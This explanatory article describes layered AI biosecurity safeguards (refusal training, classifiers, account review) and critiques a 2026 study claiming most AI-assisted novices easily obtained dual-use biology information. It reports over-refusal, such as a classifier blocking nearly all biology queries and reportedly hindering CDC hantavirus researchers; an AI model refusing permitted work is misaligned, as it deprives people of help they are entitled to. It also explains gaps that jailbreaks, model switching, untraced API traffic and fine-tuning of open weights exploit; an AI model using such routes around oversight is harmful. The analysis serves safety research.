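# Why AI-assisted novices still access sensitive biological information despite model safeguards

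## What do a chatbot's biological safeguards consist of?

The companies that make the leading AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), say they train their models to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. Yet Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that 89.6% of their AI-assisted novices had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from such models.

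Zhang and colleagues use "novice" to mean someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The sensitive information is dual-use, meaning it serves medicine or research but could also help someone who wants to cause harm. Biosecurity specialists fear uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. A safeguard is any measure, from training to account bans, that a developer uses to keep a model from giving harmful help. Developers now use several safeguards at once, and refusal by the model is only one of them.

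### From textbook facts to weapon instructions

Biological information ranges from textbook knowledge, such as which organism causes which disease or how a vaccine works, to instructions specific to a weapon. Developers have little reason to withhold textbook knowledge, since any library has it. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its safeguards are not meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Developers prohibit weapon-specific instructions for all users.

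Most of the difficulty lies in between, with requests for practical help. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* points out that nobody learns to troubleshoot a delicate virology experiment from a textbook alone. A doctoral student on a vaccine project needs that skill all the time, and so would someone trying to produce a pathogen to release it.

The wording of a request often doesn't show whether a legitimate researcher or an attacker wrote it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from ordinary medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The same sentence about growing a virus or purifying a toxin could therefore appear in a drug company's notes and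 in an attacker's. A chatbot usually has no evidence of who the user is or what they intend except what they choose to type.

### One question, layer by layer

Suppose a user of a 2026 chatbot writes that an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing and asks what is going wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's current flagship model, lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of the dual-use help that OpenAI restricts.

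*Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides safeguards into model-level and system-level measures. Model-level measures change the model's parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. System-level measures leave the parameters unchanged and use other programs to monitor or block the model's inputs and outputs.

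The best-known model-level measure is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Developers write example conversations, some with a refusal of a bioweapons request and some with a helpful and harmless answer, and train the model to imitate them. They also have people compare pairs of answers and reward the model for producing the kind that people prefer. Some developers add adversarial training, in which the examples are deliberate attempts to trick the model. All this training makes the model more or less likely to refuse based on the conversation alone, and the model doesn't check requests against a list of banned topics.

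The model can also answer in part. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company's models by default answer dual-use questions from the general public with high-level insight and leave out the detail that a novice would need. The user with the failing experiment might get a general account of why such experiments fail, but no specific fix.

This works well on ordinary requests, at least by the developer's own measurements. With no other safeguard running, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to the most severe biology prompts in OpenAI's tests and 0.970 on dual-use prompts. It scored 0.978 for avoiding over-refusal, which means refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

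A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to withhold. OpenAI keeps a fixed set of jailbreaks that automated attackers wrote to defeat its earlier models. On the high-risk biology prompts in that set, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, withheld unsafe help 5.8% of the time, while Astra withheld it 97.3% of the time. OpenAI says Sol's figure is low partly because the attackers were targeting its generation of models. Still, Sol had scored 0.943 on the severe prompts in the ordinary test. A model's safeguards can work when people ask plainly but fail against jailbreaks, which is the main reason to put separate checks around the model.

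The first check is a classifier on the prompt. A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller AI model, that reads prompts or answers and blocks or flags those it identifies as dangerous. Anthropic bases its classifier on a document it calls a constitution, which sorts uses of the model into three categories: prohibited, clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but bear on a weapons threat. The company generates artificial prompts and answers for each category and trains the classifier on them until it can tell the categories apart.

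At this stage the classifier checks the question before the model has answered it. It can detect that the topic is virology but not how much the answer will reveal, so a cautious developer has to set it to block broadly. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, answers the blocked queries instead. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier and reported about 85% fewer of these handovers in its testing, but it kept them for virology, toxicology and molecular design. The question about the failing virus experiment would presumably still go to Opus 5.

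OpenAI's fast first classifier, by contrast, checks only whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, OpenAI passes the material to a slower, more careful program without blocking anything at this stage.

That slower program is a classifier that judges the answer. It has much more information to use, because it checks the text the user would receive. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoner. It compares the answer with a taxonomy of threats and blocks any answer that falls into a high-risk part of the taxonomy. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier can trigger even earlier, because it monitors patterns in the model's internal activity while the model is still writing. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, runs a further check on the content, and then either resumes the answer or ends it.

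OpenAI makes the check on the answer stricter than the model itself, to withhold some dual-use help that refusal training alone would allow. The respiratory virus example comes from OpenAI's description of this restriction. Astra's refusal training may therefore allow an answer to that question, but the check still keeps it from the user. OpenAI also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, hoping that an input that gets past one will not necessarily get past the other.

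The last layer acts on accounts rather than individual messages. Anthropic uses what it calls offline monitoring, in which programs review conversations after they happen. These programs have more time and computing power than a check that must finish while the user waits, so they are more accurate, but they can't intervene immediately. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a set threshold goes to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The company can then add monitoring, restrict the account's access to advanced biology, suggest that the user apply for vetted status, or suspend or ban the account. It can also make Astra refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. In egregious cases, OpenAI may notify the police.

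Reviewing a user's questions after the chatbot has answered them may still help stop that person from building a weapon. According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI's research suggests that a successful weapon effort would probably take repeated questions over weeks or months. A reviewer could notice that forty questions together trace a path towards a weapon, even if none of them would trip a classifier alone, but only if the questions can be connected to one person. OpenAI says on the same grounds that it is less concerned about one response getting past one layer. Its public standard was once more demanding. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), a company representative said that "near perfection" was needed, with people quickly catching whatever automated detection missed.

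Developers test the safeguards as a whole by red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to make a system fail so that its makers can fix the flaws. According to OpenAI, most expert red-teamers can't judge how dangerous a biological answer is, and most biologists have no practice in breaking models, so the company pairs them for the most sophisticated tests.

An outside test gives some idea of how well the layers work together. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested a safeguarded configuration of Astra and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra gave a substantive answer to the rest, roughly one in six. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests. OpenAI's own tests produced near-perfect scores, and much of the difference is probably because each organisation chose its own prompts and the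 two may well disagree about what a chatbot should refuse. When SecureBio assessed Sol, it also noted that the answers that get through vary a good deal in risk.

### The app, the programming interface and the open-weight model

This description applies to a company's own app, where the developer runs every layer of protection and an account usually belongs to one person. The same model can have different protection elsewhere.

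Many people use a model through an API, which lets other companies' software send it prompts and receive its answers. Classifiers can still check these exchanges, because the model stays on servers where the developer can control the software around it. OpenAI says its monitors cover all the products that use its frontier models. Anthropic says its real-time classifiers are consistent across third-party environments, though its offline monitoring there has "some technical implementation differences".

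Account review changes more, because the account holder may be a business with thousands of users of its own, and a ban would cut them all off. OpenAI therefore lets such customers attach a safety identifier to their traffic, so that it can trace a worrying pattern to one end user. OpenAI words this as an option, not a requirement. Without the identifier, one person's forty questions are presumably much harder to pick out.

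This matters for the 89.6% figure because the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues used a tool that connected them to several companies' models, instead of signing up for each consumer app. The tool ran on a platform that logged their calls. Any developer reviewing accounts would most likely have seen a research platform, not a lone beginner interested in viruses.

Trusted access schemes are also designed to give vetted users, such as biologists, looser safeguards than the public gets. Under its scheme, Anthropic exempts approved organisations from certain classifier actions but continues to monitor them. The same model can therefore answer a question for one user but not for another.

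Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it outside the developer's control, so the developer has no accounts to review, and a classifier runs only if whoever hosts the model adds one. The refusal training comes with the download, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it changes surface behaviour while leaving the underlying abilities in place, and that further training on a small amount of chosen material can undo it. The Forum has a similar concern about programming interfaces that let customers retrain a model.

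For models that anyone can modify, it makes more sense to limit the dangerous knowledge in the model itself. Developers can filter hazardous documents out of the training data or try to remove specific knowledge after training. Both approaches have drawbacks. Knowledge of pathogens is also useful for vaccine work, and a model can develop dangerous abilities from harmless-looking material. The Frontier Model Forum says that modest effort may be enough to reverse a removal.

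### When the layers arrived

For most of the history of chatbots, refusal training was the main defence. "Historically, we've trained models to refuse dangerous requests," OpenAI wrote in June 2025. It then described the monitors, human reviewers and account suspensions it was adding for biology. It had already applied early versions of these to several models, including o3.

A month earlier, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under what it calls AI Safety Level 3, with classifiers on both prompts and answers. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but added them because it could no longer rule this out and wanted the practice. It had released its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the less strict Level 2 standard.

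OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which carries out multi-step tasks for users. The company treated it as having "High capability in the Biological and Chemical domain", according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). Keren Gu, an OpenAI safety researcher, said the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm but had switched on the safeguards anyway, Fortune (2025) reported. Google also strengthened its precautions that year, the Hindustan Times reports.

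The novices in the February 2026 study used models from this period of change, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 became available only halfway through the data collection. Zhang and colleagues report that 11% of the participants used it, so few can have encountered Anthropic's new classifiers.

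## What did the study behind the 89.6% figure measure?

The study was mainly designed to measure uplift, and the 89.6% figure came from a secondary analysis of notes that participants wrote after their tasks. Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices attempt hard biology problems, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The novices worked entirely in silico, meaning on a computer, and handled no biological material. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers.

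The researchers classed ten of the participants as non-STEM, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. These ten spent two months on written and multiple-choice tests. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 participants had a science or engineering background and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, typically on a single long coding task.

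The study classed participants as novices based on what they said about their own backgrounds. One person in the internet-only condition wrote of drawing on "past wet lab work", which is hands-on work with biological material. Some participants had also evaluated language models before or had practice writing prompts, and Zhang and colleagues describe part of the group as "expert red teamers". Because some of these biology novices were experienced with chatbots, the results may not show how easily ordinary people get past safeguards.

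The problems came from eight standard tests (benchmarks). The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well people can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with organisms that infect people. Three others test biology more generally, and Humanity's Last Exam is a broad collection of very hard questions. The remaining two are long computer tasks. One is a set of three coding problems, some with simulated laboratory equipment, and the other is a six-part design challenge called Long-Form Virology. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a typical multiple-choice question and up to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology. Every 30 minutes, they submitted their best guess so far and rated their confidence in it.

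People working with AI could use several companies' models through one tool and compare the answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 33.5% of their messages, more than any other model. They also used Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, in 37.5% of tasks. People working without AI had to avoid even the AI summaries in Google's search results. The researchers concede that someone could have used a model outside the study's platform, but they think this is unlikely because most of the people on the written tests were hourly staff who earned nothing extra for a right answer.

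Ten of the study's 57 participants made all of the nearly 400 attempts at the written tests (calculated from the paper's appendix by multiplying the number of questions on each test by the number of participants per question). The other 47 made about 60 attempts at the coding tasks. The results on virology troubleshooting and human pathogens therefore depend heavily on how those ten people used chatbots in 2025.

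### From 5% to 17%

In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. In the body of the paper, they report accuracies of about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, after adjusting for variability. Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the 4.16 figure needs explaining.

The 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. The odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, for the internet-only group and 0.17 / 0.83, or about 0.205, for the AI group. Dividing the second by the first gives 3.9, and the rounding in "about 5%" and "over 17%" can account for the difference from 4.16. Most readers will take "times more accurate" to mean the ratio of the accuracies themselves, which is closer to 3.5.

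The ratio of accuracies and the odds ratio are fairly close when accuracies are this low, but the gap between them widens as accuracy rises. On the human pathogen test, the AI group scored 41.3% and the internet-only group scored 10.4%, so the ratio of accuracies is about 4 and the odds ratio is about 6.

Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 for their odds ratio. If the internet-only group's true accuracy was 5%, that range corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% for the AI group. Even the low end is more than double the internet-only score, so I think the effect is large even though the multiplier was mislabelled.

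The large effect also started from a low base, and novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong on the adjusted average. Part of the reason is that several of the tests give no credit in the main score unless the participant picks out every correct statement from a list. When the researchers gave partial credit instead, the AI group was still ahead at every checkpoint.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. On the human pathogen test, experts scored 31.0%, about ten points below novices with AI. Experts did better on the molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% against 25.3%.

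However, the experts, who could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The extra time may explain a good part of the novices' advantage. It is fair to conclude that a beginner with a chatbot can match a specialist who has much less time. That would still worry a biosecurity specialist, since someone planning an attack would have plenty of time.

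The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. The models alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, while novices using AI scored 25.3% and 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the novices weren't using the models as effectively as they could have. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. That result is somewhat suspect because a few participants found questions from this exam and from LAB-Bench posted in full online, which led the researchers to end data collection on the exam early.

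Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark on which AI gave no advantage. Novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had given every participant the published paper describing the task's method. They suspect that participants therefore only had to read one paper carefully instead of finding the right literature, and that they could do this without a chatbot. The researchers also left a required section out of the participants' instructions and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for the last part.

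### How silence came to count as ease

The paper describes the 89.6% figure in two ways. In the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" obtaining dual-use information. In the results section, 89.6% of participants in the AI group gave "no indication of difficulty" overcoming safeguards. The researchers counted participants who didn't say it was hard, whether or not they said it was easy, so only the wording in the results section is accurate.

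After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The researchers had an AI model label these notes using a codebook, with group assignments hidden. One label, "jailbreak difficulty", applies when a participant reports "struggling with safety filters, refusal messages, or guardrails" while trying to get information from a model. The AI annotator found such reports for 10.4% of the AI group and none for the other 89.6%.

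The paper lists the questions that participants received as starting points for their notes. None is about refusals, filters or safeguards. The closest are one about whether the participant ever felt "stuck or blocked" and one about instances when the model was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating". Someone who had struggled with refusals for hours would probably have mentioned them in response to either question. The lack of such comments is therefore some evidence that refusals weren't a major obstacle for most people, but it is much weaker evidence than answers to a direct question would have been.

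Participants may have written nothing about safeguards for several reasons. They may have asked nothing that a model would refuse. They may have met a refusal, switched to another model in the tool and forgotten about it by the time they wrote their notes. Or a model may have left out details without their noticing. Some safeguards are meant to work this way. Under OpenAI's policy on dual-use questions, a novice would receive a real but vague answer. One participant on Long-Form Virology complained that the model's first suggestions were too generic, but we can't tell from the note whether a safeguard or an ordinary lapse was responsible.

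The wording became firmer as other people repeated the finding. Scale AI's summary of the study describes nearly 90% of participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers". A University of Virginia blog post, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), describes nearly 90% as reporting "no difficulty". A reader of either would naturally assume that participants had been asked whether they had difficulty.

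### Ninety per cent of what?

It is also doubtful that the percentages are shares of participants. Every proportion for the AI group in the paper's table of these labels works out to a whole number divided by 77. The 10.4%, for example, is 8 out of 77. But the study had only 57 participants, and many of them never used AI. If the 47 STEM participants split about evenly between the two conditions, the AI group would have had around 34 people.

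This denominator is inferred from the percentages, and Zhang and colleagues don't report it. But no single denominator of 57 or less can produce both 2.6% and 3.9%, the two smallest proportions in the column. The most likely explanation is probably that the researchers counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark they worked on. The figures for the internet-only group fit a denominator of 68 in the same way.

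If so, nobody outside the research team can work out what share of people had trouble with safeguards. The eight records could come from as few as one person or as many as eight, which would be anywhere from 3% to about a quarter of an AI group of 34.

Another row of the table, labeled "LLM refusal", is harder to explain. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot. The annotator applied this label to 24.7% of the AI group and 22.1% of the internet-only group, even though the internet-only participants had no model that could refuse them. The label also isn't among the 21 defined in the codebook.

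I don't think this row can support any conclusion until the researchers say what it records. If its label is taken literally, more than twice as many records mention refusals as mention difficulty with them, which would change how to interpret the 89.6%. That reading is hard to accept, though, because the internet-only group has a similar figure. The row may instead count cases in which the annotating model declined to process a note, since it was reading a lot of material about viruses. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the two groups' figures are so similar. It would also mean that the annotator may have missed some complaints about filters.

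Some of the other labels also gave odd results. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI access increased expressions of gratitude by 45 percentage points, yet the annotator found gratitude in only 10.4% of the AI group's records. The estimate gives each benchmark equal weight, which may explain part of the mismatch, and its confidence interval runs from 4 to 79 points. These labels seem too unstable for any single one to be reliable to the first decimal place.

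### Would the questions have set off a safeguard?

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, disputes the finding on different grounds, arguing that only Long-Form Virology was likely to trigger safeguards and that most of the other questions were so harmless that the lack of friction is unsurprising. The post deserves limited weight because it is one person's reaction, drafted with the help of several chatbots, but its argument is easy to check against the examples in the paper.

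Some of the material looks harmless. A participant working on Humanity's Last Exam wrote about whether a medicine would keep lowering pressure or hold it within a normal range. Another, working on a general biology question, asked the model what an ectoparasite is. A sensible developer would not want a chatbot to refuse either question, and a participant who worked on such questions had no safeguards to overcome.

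But the post goes too far in treating everything except Long-Form Virology this way. Troubleshooting a virology experiment is the kind of help that biosecurity specialists worry about most, and by 2026 OpenAI was restricting it for the general public. Zhang and colleagues also note that models sometimes refused on other benchmarks. The paper gives one figure for everything together, but a better estimate would report complaints about safeguards for the virology and pathogen questions alone.

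Safeguards clearly affected the models' results on Long-Form Virology. The researchers ran o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark without human involvement. Each model attempted each part ten times, and two of the four refused most or all of the prompts. The researchers scored every refusal as zero, which lowered the models' average score.

AI gave novices a measurable advantage on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, some models mostly refused when tested alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing advantage to the paper they gave participants, and they may well be right. But refusals could also have contributed, and the study's design can't separate the two explanations. If refusals did contribute, the result would be an example of safeguards working.

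### Which safeguards were running?

The study covers models with quite different safeguards. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes how the company trained both models to reason about its safety policies when a prompt looks unsafe. OpenAI judged that neither model reached its "High" level of biological capability. It still ran a separate monitor on both to detect prompts about biological and chemical threats and have the model withhold its advice, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. To prepare for this, OpenAI's red team spent about 1,000 hours identifying unsafe conversations.

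Of the Claude models named in the paper, only Opus 4 had Anthropic's new classifiers, and few participants used it. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the four models the researchers tested alone, stayed under the less strict Level 2 standard, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic also exempts some users from the classifiers' restrictions. A biosecurity research project would be a natural candidate, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they had an exemption.

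Two of the four models refused Long-Form Virology, but only Opus 4 had Anthropic's stricter protections, so at least one refusal must have come from a model's own training or some other filter. Older and simpler safeguards could evidently stop requests too, at least when a model was given the task with no earlier conversation and no user was there to ask again.

The paper's largest omission is a description of Gemini 2.5 Pro's safeguards. The model handled a third of all the messages, so its safeguards probably shaped the participants' experience more than any others. The paper doesn't describe the filtering on the study's own tool either, which also offered a range of other models. It doesn't report whether OpenAI's monitor covered requests sent through the tool, or whether the tool added or removed any checks. The 89.6% figure therefore applies to one research tool with unknown safeguards,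 and it doesn't show how the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have responded to the same people.

### Do safeguards "hardly even mitigate" misuse?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their figure that current safety techniques fail to prevent dangerous and successful use of AI in biology and "hardly even mitigate such use in realistic situations".

The study measured uplift by comparing people who had AI models with people who had none. It doesn't show how much more uplift the novices would have had without safeguards. A better test of that would compare people using the same model with and without them. The safeguards may have made almost no difference, or they may have removed a good deal of help that nobody noticed was missing.

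The situation wasn't especially realistic either. Participants answered examination questions for an hourly wage, through a research platform, and had no reason to hide what they were doing. Unlike them, someone attempting an attack would have to ask about a particular organism and come back over weeks as things went wrong, on an account that the developer could review and ban. But an attacker would also be more determined than people who gained nothing from persisting, so it isn't clear whether the artificial setting raised or lowered the result.

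The researchers may already have the data to settle much of this, because their tool automatically logged every query except those to Deep Research. They could use the logs to count how often each model refused, on which questions, and whether the participant then got the answer from a different model, but they report no such count. Jones and other researchers had argued in 2024 that people could misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason for offering several models at once. *Novice Uplift?* rightly criticizes them for not tracking whether participants switched models after a refusal.

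I think the test scores are the best evidence that safeguards let a lot through, and the researchers could have made this argument without the 89.6% figure. Novices with AI scored more than five times as high as those without it on virology troubleshooting, and about four times as high on human pathogens. They couldn't have done so if the models had refused most of their requests. Whatever safeguards were running in mid-2025 left enough help available for people with degrees in English and film to compete with hurried specialists on these tests.

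That conclusion is narrower than theirs. It covers sensitive test questions, many of which the developers may never have intended to block, and not instructions specific to a weapon. It also covers only answers on a screen, and in the laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), strong results on knowledge tests didn't fully carry over to physical experiments. The models are now more than a year old, so the later red-team tests are a better guide to the safeguards on current models.

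### Misleading answers instead of refusals

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a different kind of safeguard. They "observe" that refusals are often less effective than plausible answers that are wrong or misleading. A refusal is easy to recognise, so a determined person knows to look elsewhere, but a false answer might leave the same person confidently pursuing an approach that won't work.

The paper did not test whether deliberately false answers work better than refusals, and no participant received such answers. Scale AI's summary says only that they "may be more effective". *Novice Uplift?* calls this the study's most actionable finding, although it is a proposal.

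The proposal is reasonable to test, and some of the results indirectly support it. Participants were badly overconfident. When people in the AI group said they were 100% sure, their average accuracy was only about 45%. A novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones when using a model designed to help would presumably struggle even more with one designed to deceive.

But the annotator found signs that participants verified the models' output in 83.1% of the AI group's records, and signs that they were unsure which model to believe in 51.9%. One participant on the virology test noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other and did outside research to settle it. If only one company gave misleading answers, a user with access to another company's model might discover the deception in the same way. People who knew that a company did this would also have more reason to check all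 of its models' answers.

The proposal doesn't solve the detection problem either. A developer would still have to recognise a dangerous request before answering it falsely, so unrecognised requests would get past this safeguard just as they get past refusals. When the developer does recognise a request but misjudges the person behind it, a false answer does more harm than a refusal. A doctoral student on a vaccine project who is refused unnecessarily loses some time and asks a colleague, but one who gets a convincing false answer may build an experiment on it.

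## What do developers promise to block, and what do they choose to allow?

The leading developers promise to stop their models from giving substantial help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, but they don't promise to withhold sensitive biological information in general. Much of the dual-use information in the study by Zhang and colleagues falls outside that promise, so a chatbot that gives it to a novice may be working as its developer intended.

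### When a company has to add safeguards

Each company sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but it does not have to be new. According to *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessments, the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed this threshold.

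CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could take such a weapon from design to release. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, so CB-2 has little to do with novices.

Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The earlier wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording is about replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but on its face this is a harder test than assisting a team that already has experts, so a model could pass the old threshold without reaching the new one.

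OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is its "High" level. OpenAI's safety report on *ChatGPT agent* defines a High model as one that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High models make existing routes to severe harm easier, while models at the next level, "Critical", could open up unprecedented new routes. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI has treated both GPT-5 and the GPT-5.6 family as High in biology.

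Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks, and the 2025 editions set similar thresholds. A model would reach Google DeepMind's threshold if it gave people with few resources enough help to cause severe harm. It would reach Meta's if it enabled a catastrophe that people could not cause without it. xAI's framework was unusual in setting a numerical target, which was for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests.

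### How good do the safeguards have to be?

Anthropic says that once a model reaches CB-1, its developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. The safeguards should also be hard to get around reliably with jailbreaks.

However, Anthropic presents this standard as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to keep certain measures in place, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, red-teaming and controls on who gets exemptions. It expects these measures to meet the standard but says it "cannot make guarantees" when attackers keep adapting. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, counts the measures among the commitments Anthropic makes regardless of what its competitors do.

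This is weaker than Anthropic's earlier policy, which committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level. Anthropic says it made the change because the overall danger depends on every developer, and if the careful ones stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

OpenAI still states its commitment as an outcome. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal group of safety leaders reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

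In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation, so the new document did not replace the High threshold.

Neither company puts a number on "significantly", "meaningfully" or "sufficiently", and their promises concern the likelihood of a catastrophe rather than any particular answer. A transcript of a chatbot explaining an alarming piece of virology therefore can't prove on its own that the developer broke its promise. Outsiders would also need to know how much the answer helps, how many people could get it and what else would stop them from causing a catastrophe.

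Developers hold most of that evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess risks such as the model acting autonomously, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. The critique argues that one is warranted because Anthropic's conclusion relies largely on subjective evidence and the company has become less confident in that conclusion.

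### Three kinds of request

The rules for individual requests are more concrete than the thresholds. The table compares how the two companies treat members of the public who use their main 2026 models.

| Kind of request | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) |
|---|---|---|
| General microbiology, such as coursework or understanding a diagnosis | Answers, though the classifier still catches some harmless questions | Answers |
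| Dual-use troubleshooting, such as a failing virology experiment | Hands the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability | Gives general insight without the practical detail, and blocks some higher-risk answers |
| Help specific to a weapon | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The companies agree on the top and bottom rows. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse instructions, tactics or planning that could harm people. The companies differ on dual-use work, where Anthropic changes which model answers and OpenAI changes how much the answer contains.

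A request handed to Opus 5 may still be answered. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that biology and chemistry researchers will be limited to Opus-class models for now, so Anthropic evidently expects those models to do some professional work. But Anthropic also offers vetted scientists a version of Opus with looser safeguards, which suggests that the ordinary version still blocks some of that work.

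What developers block has also changed as models have improved. When Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Opus 4 in 2025, it told Time that it wasn't trying to block every misuse and wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). A year later, it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked. Anthropic relaxed the classifier in August 2026 but deliberately kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

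Most of the material that Zhang and colleagues tested belongs in the first two rows. The virology troubleshooting questions are dual-use, and in 2025, when the novices took part, the public rules on such questions left room for at least a general answer. A participant who got such an answer obtained dual-use information with little difficulty, but the safeguards may still have worked as the developer intended.

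### Why allow so much?

Developers allow many biology questions mainly because a great many people need the answers for good purposes, such as public health work and drug development. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's leadership was unwilling to have its models refuse biology questions on a large scale, according to Digital Trends.

The same investigation gave an example of the problems a stricter developer can cause. During an outbreak of hantavirus, a rodent-borne infection that can be fatal, Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public-health agency, who were trying to work with information about a pathogen. This is a particular problem during an outbreak, when researchers are in a hurry and need to ask about the same pathogen that triggers a classifier.

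Little else is public about the episode, and its timing is puzzling. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reported that the CDC's parent department barred its employees from using Claude in 2026 because President Trump was trying to blacklist Anthropic across the government. The researchers may have run into the restrictions before the ban, or they may have had access some other way. A May 2026 forum post by pell, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, describes a similar problem for an ordinary user, who was offered an older model instead. That is only one person's account, but it fits how Anthropic says its safeguards work.

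Both companies admit that over-refusal hinders legitimate research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

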